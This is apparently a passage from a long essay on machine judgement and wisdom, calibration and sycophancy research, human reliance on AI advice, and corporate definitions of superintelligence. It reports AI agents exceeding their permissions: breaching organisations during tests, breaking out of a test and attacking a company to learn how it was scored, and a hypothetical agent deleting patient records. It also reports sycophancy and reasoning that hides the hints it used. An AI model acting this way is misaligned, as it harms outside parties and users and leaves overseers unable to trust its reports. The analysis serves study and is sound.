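Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made a similar distinction for machines in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He uses "reckoning" for the calculation and pattern recognition at which computers excel, and "judgment" for careful, dispassionate thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and suits the situation. His distinction is close to Weizenbaum's between calculation and judgement, but Smith says more about what machines lack.

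Smith thinks judgement requires a system to be answerable to the world itself, not only to its representation of it. Suppose the hospital's records give the violinist's weight as 26 kilograms because someone typed 62 backwards. A system that only reckons might calculate a dose for that weight. A programmer could add a check for unlikely weights, but it would catch only the mistakes the programmer had thought of. A good doctor is trying to treat the patient herself, so she cares whether the record is accurate. Smith draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

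If a system looked for errors in its records, asked when it was unsure and stopped when it might do harm, a patient would be just as safe whether or not it cared. Smith can reply that nobody could list every situation in advance, and that an uncaring system will fail in the ones nobody listed. People can test that prediction by putting machines in unfamiliar situations. Smith also fears that people will get used to reckoning and start to expect nothing more from one another, and that worry would remain even if the machines passed.

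*Antiqua et Nova*, a note published by two Vatican departments in January 2025, describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and openness to what is true and good. It says that AI researchers judge intelligence by how well a system performs tasks, and that AI is therefore a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. On this view, making a machine more capable brings it no closer to wisdom. The note also warns against making AI a substitute for God, to whom the first recorded use of "superintelligence" referred.

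Much of this rests on Catholic teaching about the soul, so it won't persuade readers who reject that teaching. But they may still accept the note's claim that only human beings are moral agents who can bear responsibility. For example, if the hospital gives the violinist the wrong drug, her family will want a person to answer for it.

### Machines that monitor their own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI systems are especially bad at metacognition, or monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Grossmann, Bengio and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell are among the paper's eleven authors.

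In their view, people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't settle. Some involve values with no common scale, such as survival and music. Others change the person who has to decide. After a year without playing, the violinist might care less about music, and it isn't obvious whether her present or future preferences should count. In other cases, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is too unlike past experience.

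People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies. These include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and stories about how events might unfold. But the strategies often conflict. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust the expert" are both good rules, and a doctor who knows both still has to choose between them. Metacognitive strategies help her get the information she needs, choose a rule and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues list six examples, which the violinist's doctor could apply as follows:

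| Metacognitive process | What the doctor might do |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Admit that she doesn't know how the drug affects people of 78 |
| Epistemic deference | Accept a colleague's view on a question he knows better |
| Scenario flexibility | Plan for the treatment failing as well as for its succeeding |
| Context adaptability | Notice that this patient differs from those in the trial |
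| Perspective seeking | Ask the nurses and the husband what they have seen |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognise that husband and wife want different things and take both into account |

They propose training a model first to recognise when a situation requires, for example, humility, and then to act humbly. They would test it on new, detailed versions of the dilemmas that psychologists give people, and score its reasoning as well as its conclusions. They admit that no advance test can replace real-world experience, and conclude that people should introduce such machines into the world slowly.

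Johnson and colleagues also suggest that aligning machines with wise strategies may work better than aligning them with the "right" values, since people disagree about values and change them. One strategy would be to favour inaction when an act might be harmful by any of several human standards. That seems sensible for a machine that is about to delete a database, but it is less helpful in a hospital, where doing nothing can kill the patient.

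Most of the six processes would also be useful to someone with bad aims, such as a burglar who needs to recognise what he doesn't know about an alarm. Johnson and colleagues reply that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, so perhaps wise machines would be too. But people grow up among others and need their goodwill, which could explain why these traits go together in humans. In 2019, a group of wisdom researchers agreed on a common definition that included moral aims alongside metacognition, which suggests they didn't expect one to guarantee the other.

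### Whether models know what they don't know

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, tested whether models' confidence in their answers matched their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error, roughly the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 89 percentage points. OpenAI's stronger o1 model answered 8% correctly, with an error of 83 points. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the exam includes only questions that leading models had got wrong. Still, a well-calibrated model would be expected to notice that the questions were hard and report lower confidence.

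Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will beat one that admits ignorance. OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
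|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini does slightly better than the newer model under the usual scoring. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. If t is 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, so a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so a model that is less sure will score higher on average by saying that it doesn't know.

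Models' factual knowledge and their ability to recognise its limits can also improve at different rates. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered a little over half of the firm's factual questions correctly, more than any earlier model. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a few months later, answered hardly more questions correctly but gave wrong answers to only about half of the rest. So developers can improve this kind of judgement when they try, but making a model more knowledgeable doesn't automatically improve it.

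Training a model to reason can make it worse at recognising unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no good answer, such as questions with a false premise or maths problems missing necessary information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, where that training had made them better at solving problems. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

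This resembles Stanovich and West's finding that intelligence helps people most when someone tells them what to watch for. The causes may differ, though, because the reasoning models had practised on problems that all had answers and had learned to give an answer.

### Sycophancy and advice

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases. Most of these changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one (43.5% of all cases), but in 14.7% of all cases the models gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

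Sycophancy about personal matters is harder to measure because they have no answer key. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave models the same moral conflict from each person's side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. The models can't have been applying a consistent moral view in those cases, whatever the right view was.

Making models larger has not by itself stopped sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google researchers found in 2023 that it increased with size in one family of models. Training is a likelier cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model, though more capable of pleasing people, flattered them excessively. OpenAI later said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as whether people clicked a thumbs-up.

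Models can do very well when they give considered moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" with the columnist's own. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is evidence against the idea that machines can't reason about life. But the participants rated how good the advice seemed to them, and they judged replies to single letters. GPT-4o was also one of the models that agreed with both sides of a quarrel.

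### Research mathematics and authorised scope

QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. That tier has 43 research-level problems, and the model went on to solve the last one that no AI had solved. When the tier opened in July 2025 with a somewhat different set of problems, the best score was about 5%.

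Later that month, news came that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do.

Despite the extraordinary mathematical ability of OpenAI's models, the company could not yet rely on them to respect limits. The comparison involves two different models and tests that have little in common, so it doesn't show that better mathematics leads to worse judgement.

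A machine can exceed its authority for different reasons. Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, to stop a hospital's appointment website from showing an error, and the agent deletes the patient record that causes it. The agent may have lacked information, because nobody told it to leave the records alone and it mistook the record for test data. It may have used poor judgement, going ahead without asking even though it could see that it might be deleting something important. Or it may have had a bad goal, to make the error disappear, and pursued it while understanding that the hospital would object.

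The hospital can learn more by running the task again on a copy of the website, with a clear instruction not to change any records. If the agent now obeys, missing information probably caused at least part of the problem. If it obeys clear rules but never asks about unclear ones, its judgement is poor. If it breaks a clear rule and hides what it did, the hospital has more reason to suspect its goals. This evidence is imperfect, because an agent that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual.

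Incidents in 2026 fit more than one of these explanations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that people had set up wrongly. The set-up mistakes suggest that missing information played a part. But poor judgement may have played a part too, because a careful human tester who saw signs of a real company would stop and ask.

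After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked an outside company, the research organisation METR investigated. It reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. There is nothing wrong with wanting to know that, but the agents were apparently willing to attack a company to find out. Making bottles in Wiener's factory was likewise fine until the warehouse was full. It is hard to separate a bad goal from bad judgement in a case like this, because an agent that gave proper weight to other people's property would have had both a better goal and better judgement.

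### Whether wisdom is only good reasoning

A sceptic could say that all this evidence concerns ordinary reasoning mistakes, such as failing to notice a false premise or giving up a right answer because someone complained, and that better reasoners will make fewer of them. On this view, "wisdom" is a flattering name for thinking well about difficult matters, and it should increase as capability grows.

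The sceptic may well be right that judgement is a set of skills that machines can learn. Burgoyne and colleagues found a substantial link between intelligence and rationality. They also cite evidence that more intelligent people are more likely to get reasoning problems right with their first, intuitive answer, which suggests that good reasoning can become a habit. Newer models are also much more likely to answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer. But developers had to aim for that improvement, and *AbstentionBench* shows that training for one kind of reasoning can damage another, so a machine won't necessarily learn good judgement while it is learning something else.

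In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. It described wisdom as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. This definition makes wisdom sound like a capability, but whether something is an error depends on one's goals. A machine that counted sand without making large mistakes would be wise by this definition, unless the goal of counting sand was itself a large error.

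One prize-winner, Chris Leong, argued in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* that AI companies should stop pursuing an intelligence explosion and try to start a "wisdom explosion" instead. He imagines groups of people and AI systems, perhaps across several organisations, becoming wiser together. Wisdom would help them gain more of it, because wise people are better at telling good advice from bad and at seeing which of their assumptions to question.

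Leong expects this to be safer than a race for capability. The wisest people we know don't all have great intellectual power, so fairly weak models might be enough. Reckless people would be less interested in wisdom, and worse at producing it, since they would be part of the system. If they did obtain it, they might realise how foolish they had been. Leong deliberately defines wisdom loosely and asks readers to supply their own definition.

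The same process could also go wrong. A group with slightly poor judgement would choose slightly worse advisers, who would help it choose even worse ones. Meanwhile, its members might feel they were growing wiser. Sycophantic machines would make this more likely. Leong accepts that intelligence is much easier to train than wisdom, because developers can use problems with known solutions. To train wisdom, they would need to recognise wise answers before becoming wise themselves, which is a serious obstacle. He thinks they might not need to be very wise at the start, as long as they were not too ideological to change course.

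Another entrant, Rudolf Laine, gave a reason to expect wisdom from language models. He argued that wisdom consists largely of good intuitions built from a lot of experience, and much less of reasoning through each problem from scratch. Language models also acquire their habits from a vast number of examples, so if he is right, they might be better suited to wisdom than Smith supposes. But the experience in their training data is mostly secondhand and limited to what people chose to write down, and people record good advice more often than they record what happened when someone followed it.

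Intuition of this kind is also hard to check. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. Her colleagues are right to listen, because they have seen her be right before and can usually guess what sort of thing she has noticed. They would have much less idea what lay behind a machine's judgement, and the machine might reach the same judgement, for the same bad reason, in a thousand hospitals at once.

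Johnson and colleagues think wiser machines would be easier to understand, because a system that monitors its own thinking can report on it. But they admit that people may make up plausible accounts of their reasoning afterwards, and that a machine could too. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time.

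A written argument can be useful even if it isn't how the machine reached its answer. If the hospital system advises the doctor against chemotherapy and its stated reason is that the trial included nobody over 65, she can check that against the trial. If it cites only its extensive experience for the same advice, she can't tell whether the advice rests on the patients' ages or on a misreading of the violinist's weight.

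## How people decide whether to trust a machine's answer, 2015–2026

A doctor can sometimes check a machine's advice against the clinical trial behind it, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have no trial to consult. They judge the answer by how well the chatbot did last time, its name, how sure it sounds, and often whether they like the answer. Appropriate reliance means following a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

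### The cost of trusting a machine equally on everything

Suppose the violinist asks a chatbot factual questions, such as whether grapefruit interferes with her pills, and also asks it for advice about quarrels with her husband. The chatbot is right on 95% of the facts but only 60% of the quarrels. On her own, with a reference book and a night's sleep, she would be right on 70% of the facts and 75% of the quarrels. (These figures are invented, and they assume that someone could score advice about a quarrel, perhaps by asking the couple a year later what she should have done.) She has checked dozens of the chatbot's factual answers and found nearly all of them correct, so she now trusts it equally on both kinds of question.

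| | Follows the chatbot | Decides for herself |
|---|---|---|
| 100 factual questions | 95 right | 70 right |
| 100 quarrels | 60 right | 75 right |

If she follows the chatbot on everything, she gets 155 of the 200 right, compared with 145 if she never uses it. If she used it only for facts, she would get 170 right. By trusting it on quarrels as she does on facts, she makes 15 fewer good decisions in every 100 quarrels. She may never notice, because she still does better overall than she did without the chatbot. But if she asked about more than five quarrels for every three factual questions, she would do better never using it than following it on everything.

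The loss grows when mistakes do more harm, as they did for the skipper who relied on an overconfident forecaster. Suppose the violinist would gain one point by breaking off contact with her sister if the advice is right, and lose four if it is wrong. The advice looks worth taking at 95% reliability, but at the true rate of 60% she would lose one point on average.

To rely on a machine appropriately, people need to know which subjects it is good at, but they also need to tell who is right when they disagree with it. If a person and a chatbot judge 100 quarrels, each with two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated and both are wrong in only 10 quarrels, a person who could always tell who was right would get the other 90 right. People seldom get near this ideal. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of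 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Around 2015, researchers worried more about people trusting machines too little than too much. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and then saw the true results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a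 cash bonus of $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. In the first, betting on it earned an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for betting on oneself. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts. The model did better in what 83% of them saw, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The reported statistics imply correlations of 0.12 to 0.38 between seeing both perform and rejecting the model, a small to fairly large effect. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's own mistakes were larger, but seeing them did not consistently reduce their confidence in themselves.

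A bonus of $1.78 means the model came close enough on fewer than two forecasts in ten. People who watched it saw it miss repeatedly, so they understandably lost faith in it, but they were wrong to turn to a forecaster who missed even more often. People in the control group, who had seen no forecasts, were more confident in the model than in themselves, so "aversion" does not describe them. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

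*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to show the opposite. In one of its six experiments, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from people. According to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*, the first group moved 45% of the way towards the advice and the second group 30%. Someone who first guessed 70 kilograms and was advised 80 would end up at 74.5 kilograms in the first group and 73 in the second. The difference between the groups is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

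*Algorithm appreciation* reports that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person when they predicted how popular songs would be and who would find whom attractive. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly, which made their predictions less accurate.

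The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues tested people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's control group hadn't either, and they also thought well of the model. People seem to expect a lot of an algorithm until they see it fail. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* passes on another explanation, that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. That fits Dietvorst's experiments poorly, because his participants were judging strangers.

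If seeing mistakes drives people away, chatbots have an advantage over the admissions model. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast, but the violinist gets no such result to check the chatbot's answer about a quarrel against. The way the chatbot writes can also mislead her. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, reported that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

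### Algorithm, robot or artificial intelligence

In both sets of experiments, the researchers used words such as "statistical model" and "algorithm". Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the choice of word matters. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, with no further information, and rated the system it named. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning", and as more like a human being than most of the other terms. The choice of term had a substantial effect, accounting for 18% of the variation in how competent people thought the system was.

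The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks. The term they had read made no significant difference. They thought, for example, that machines would do better than people at forecasting the weather but worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat all machines as alike.

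In the second experiment, on trust, 622 participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system told him which factory machinery to inspect. In the other, it rated his performance by analysing his phone calls with customers. Within each version, the researchers changed only the system's name or replaced the system with a human manager. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", the term that had sounded most capable in the first experiment.

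No term earned the most trust for every task. People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than any other machine term for judging Chris's phone calls, but less than any other for assigning his inspections. For the inspections, they trusted a "robot" or a "computer program" about as much as a human manager, but trusted "artificial intelligence" less. The participants, most of them British, answered a single question about trust in an imaginary system before ChatGPT existed. They received no answer to follow or reject, so the experiment measured their impressions of the system rather than their reliance on it.

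Other experiments also give mixed results. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes an experiment with 552 participants in which the term used for AI affected how anxious they felt about it. Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human-like terms and some not. Overall, people did not trust the products more when the descriptions were human-like, though the effect varied with the kind of product.

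No published experiment seems to have tested how the word "superintelligence" affects trust. Existing results don't allow a confident guess, because a grander name could make a machine sound more capable but also make people warier of it. A good test would give people the same answers, some right and some wrong, under the names "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence", and record which answers they followed. If the new name made people follow more of both the right and the wrong answers, they would be relying on the machine more without being any better at judging which answers to trust. Comparing surveys from before and after a change of wording, such as the Census Bureau's, would be a much weaker test, because news about AI also changes in the meantime.

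### Telling people what a chatbot wants

A description of a machine's motives can have a larger effect than its name. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT asked 310 people to talk to a chatbot offering mental-health support. They told one group that it cared about its users, another that it would try to manipulate them, and a third that it had no motives. In every group, some people talked to the language model GPT-3 and others to a simple program in the style of ELIZA.

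People who expected a caring chatbot rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. About 88% of them came to believe it was empathetic, compared with 44% of those who had heard it was manipulative. The description had more effect with GPT-3 than with the simple program. One reason may be that people who expected kindness wrote more warmly and GPT-3 answered in the same tone, which made their expectation partly true.

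The researchers didn't measure whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, so nobody knows whether the description made their reliance better or worse. But a company that calls its chatbot caring could raise users' trust without improving its answers. Warnings might not offset this, since more than half of the people who received one didn't believe it.

### Moral advice

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues tested whether people adopt a chatbot's moral opinions. They had asked ChatGPT more than once whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it had argued sometimes for and sometimes against. Each of 767 Americans then read one of these answers and judged one of two acts, either diverting a runaway trolley towards one person or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came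 from a human moral adviser.

Both groups tended to follow the moral advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. At least some of them must have been mistaken, because the advice changed how people answered. It is reasonable to change one's mind after a good argument, but people in this experiment moved towards whichever conclusion they happened to receive.

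The advice in the trolley experiment was short and came from an early version of ChatGPT. People rate later models' advice very highly. In 2025 research, Dillion and colleagues found that Americans slightly preferred GPT-4o's replies to those of an ethics columnist. They also found that people preferred an earlier GPT model's moral explanations to those of a representative sample of Americans. Here too, people rated only how good the answers seemed to them.

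Many people already ask for this kind of help. The AI Philosopher, a newsletter, reports on an early 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 13% had used AI for mental-health advice and 93% of those users had found it helpful. It also cites a YouGov survey in which 13% of American adults, and 23% of those under 30, had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they hadn't told a human. The 93% measures satisfaction, which can be high even when the advice is bad, so it isn't comparable to the violinist's 95%.

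### When the answer flatters the user

The clearest evidence that people's satisfaction with an answer misleads them comes from research on sycophancy, which is common in the personal advice language models give. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The chatbot took the participant's side in half of the conversations and the opposite side in the rest.

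People whose chatbot had agreed with them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group. They were also half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read an imaginary dilemma and a single reply. There, people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. The participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of the letters from people who had received flattering replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

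People also preferred the chatbot that had agreed with them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They trusted its competence 8% more and its moral character 9% more. Some called it "objective" or "honest", although the researchers had instructed it to agree.

One experiment tested whether labelling replies as AI-written would make their flattery less effective. Participants read identical replies, some attributed to a person and others to an AI system. People trusted the replies less if they thought an AI had written them, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. What people say about a machine (trust) can therefore differ from what they do with its answers (reliance). The labelling experiments of Langer and colleagues measured only trust, so they do not show whether labels change reliance.

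The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they instructed the disagreeing model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them surer. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The experiments also recorded people's intentions shortly after a conversation, and many people who feel they were in the right apologise a few days later.

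Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political opinions in 2025. Across three experiments with more than 3,000 participants, short conversations with chatbots that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also considered these chatbots unbiased, while they considered chatbots that disagreed with them biased. People who choose a chatbot because it seems fair may therefore choose one that shares their opinions.

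This changes the earlier calculation for the violinist. A chatbot that usually takes her side will usually be wrong about the same quarrels she is, so its mistakes are no longer unrelated to hers. If it agrees with her every time, it is right in 75 quarrels out of 100, as she is, but consulting it can't correct her in the other 25 and only makes her surer that she is right.

### Why being persuasive is no evidence of being right

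Flattery tells people what they already think, but machines have also become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

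The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Ordinary people from an online survey panel trailed the AI systems by 8.2 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after training against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

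The advantage seems to come largely from quantity. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Group averages usually correlate more strongly than individual conversations do, and these figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

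Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

Being convinced by an answer is evidence that it is right only to the extent that right answers convince people more often than wrong ones do. The chatbot in the earlier example gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers about quarrels. If 80% of each kind convince the violinist, she accepts 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones. That is 60% right, the same as the chatbot's answers overall, so being convinced doesn't help her identify the right ones. If only 40% of the wrong answers convinced her, she would accept 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and 75% of the answers she accepted would be right.

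The persuaders in these experiments were also arguing for assigned positions, so their success, like a barrister's record of wins, doesn't show that they were on the right side. People would learn more about a chatbot's honesty by asking it to argue the other side and seeing whether it was just as convincing. This doesn't mean that persuasive machines are usually wrong. Some of the models made more accurate claims, on average, than the human persuaders did, but users still have to check a claim to know whether it is true.

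In another experiment, an AI system also drew larger donations than professional fundraisers did. After talking to one or the other, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had collected for. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating about four and a half months afterwards. The participants were also paid to have a long text conversation with a stranger, which few people would do for a political campaign. People who consult a chatbot every evening already choose to talk to it, and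 it can influence them again before the effect of the last conversation fades.

### What people say about trust

Trusting a machine's answers is different from approving of the companies that develop it. A pharmacist may believe everything a chatbot tells her about drug interactions and still want the government to halt the development of superintelligence. Someone who wants faster progress may not trust a chatbot's answers on any subject.

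In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. How people feel about AI's growing use is weak evidence of whether they would believe its answers. In a 2019 survey experiment, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that asking about "AI", "robots" or both made no difference to whether people thought the technology should be carefully managed. That result concerns policy, so it can't be compared with Langer and colleagues' findings about trust.

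Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. In the summer of 2025, the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of those who had seen AI-written answers at the top of their search results, half said they trusted them, and about a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources.

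People's stated trust may be a poor guide to their behaviour here too. In the Melbourne survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy, a larger share than said they were willing to trust it. Neither survey compared people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they had received. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a country where 57% of people trust AI relies on it more or less sensibly than a country where 39% do. The answer could depend on whether people there mostly ask it factual questions or ask for advice about their marriages.

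## Companies, campaigners and legislators write their own definitions, 2023 to autumn 2026

People have used chatbots but not superintelligence, so pollsters who ask about it, companies that promise to build it and legislators who want to ban it all have to explain what it is. Their definitions differ in whom the machine has to outperform, at how many tasks and by how much.

### What the companies say they are building

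In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which described superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's 2018 charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition compares AI with humans at paid work, so it leaves out things people aren't paid to do, such as the violinist deciding what her last years are for.

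The three also forecast that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. That comparison is more demanding, because a company of 200,000 people can do many things that its cleverest employee can't. Their definition did not include control. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on control and admitted that it had no way to steer a superintelligent AI or stop it "going rogue".

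Google DeepMind's researchers gave a more exact definition. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by the share of people they outperform. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Superintelligence is the top level, where a system outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition sets no minimum margin, so a machine slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify.

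Morris and colleagues also include a little judgement in their definition. They think a system can't be general without some metacognition, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. An agent that deleted a patient's record without asking would fall short on the second ability, however good its programming was. They rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from tool to independent agent, because people can choose to use a very capable system as a tool.

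Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not define superintelligence in his essay *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), but on an earnings call the same day he described it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. In the essay, he promises everyone a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them achieve their goals and become the person they aspire to be. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, except that each user directs a separate machine. Zuckerberg doesn't explain why people should direct a machine that surpasses them in every way, which would include understanding what matters. Nor does he say what happens when two neighbours tell their machines to get them the same house.

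Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, includes good behaviour in his definition of superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he describes very advanced capabilities that "always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He prefers systems that work within limits, often in one field, and gives medicine as an example. Microsoft had reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged about 20%. The doctors could not consult colleagues or reference books, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real hospital.

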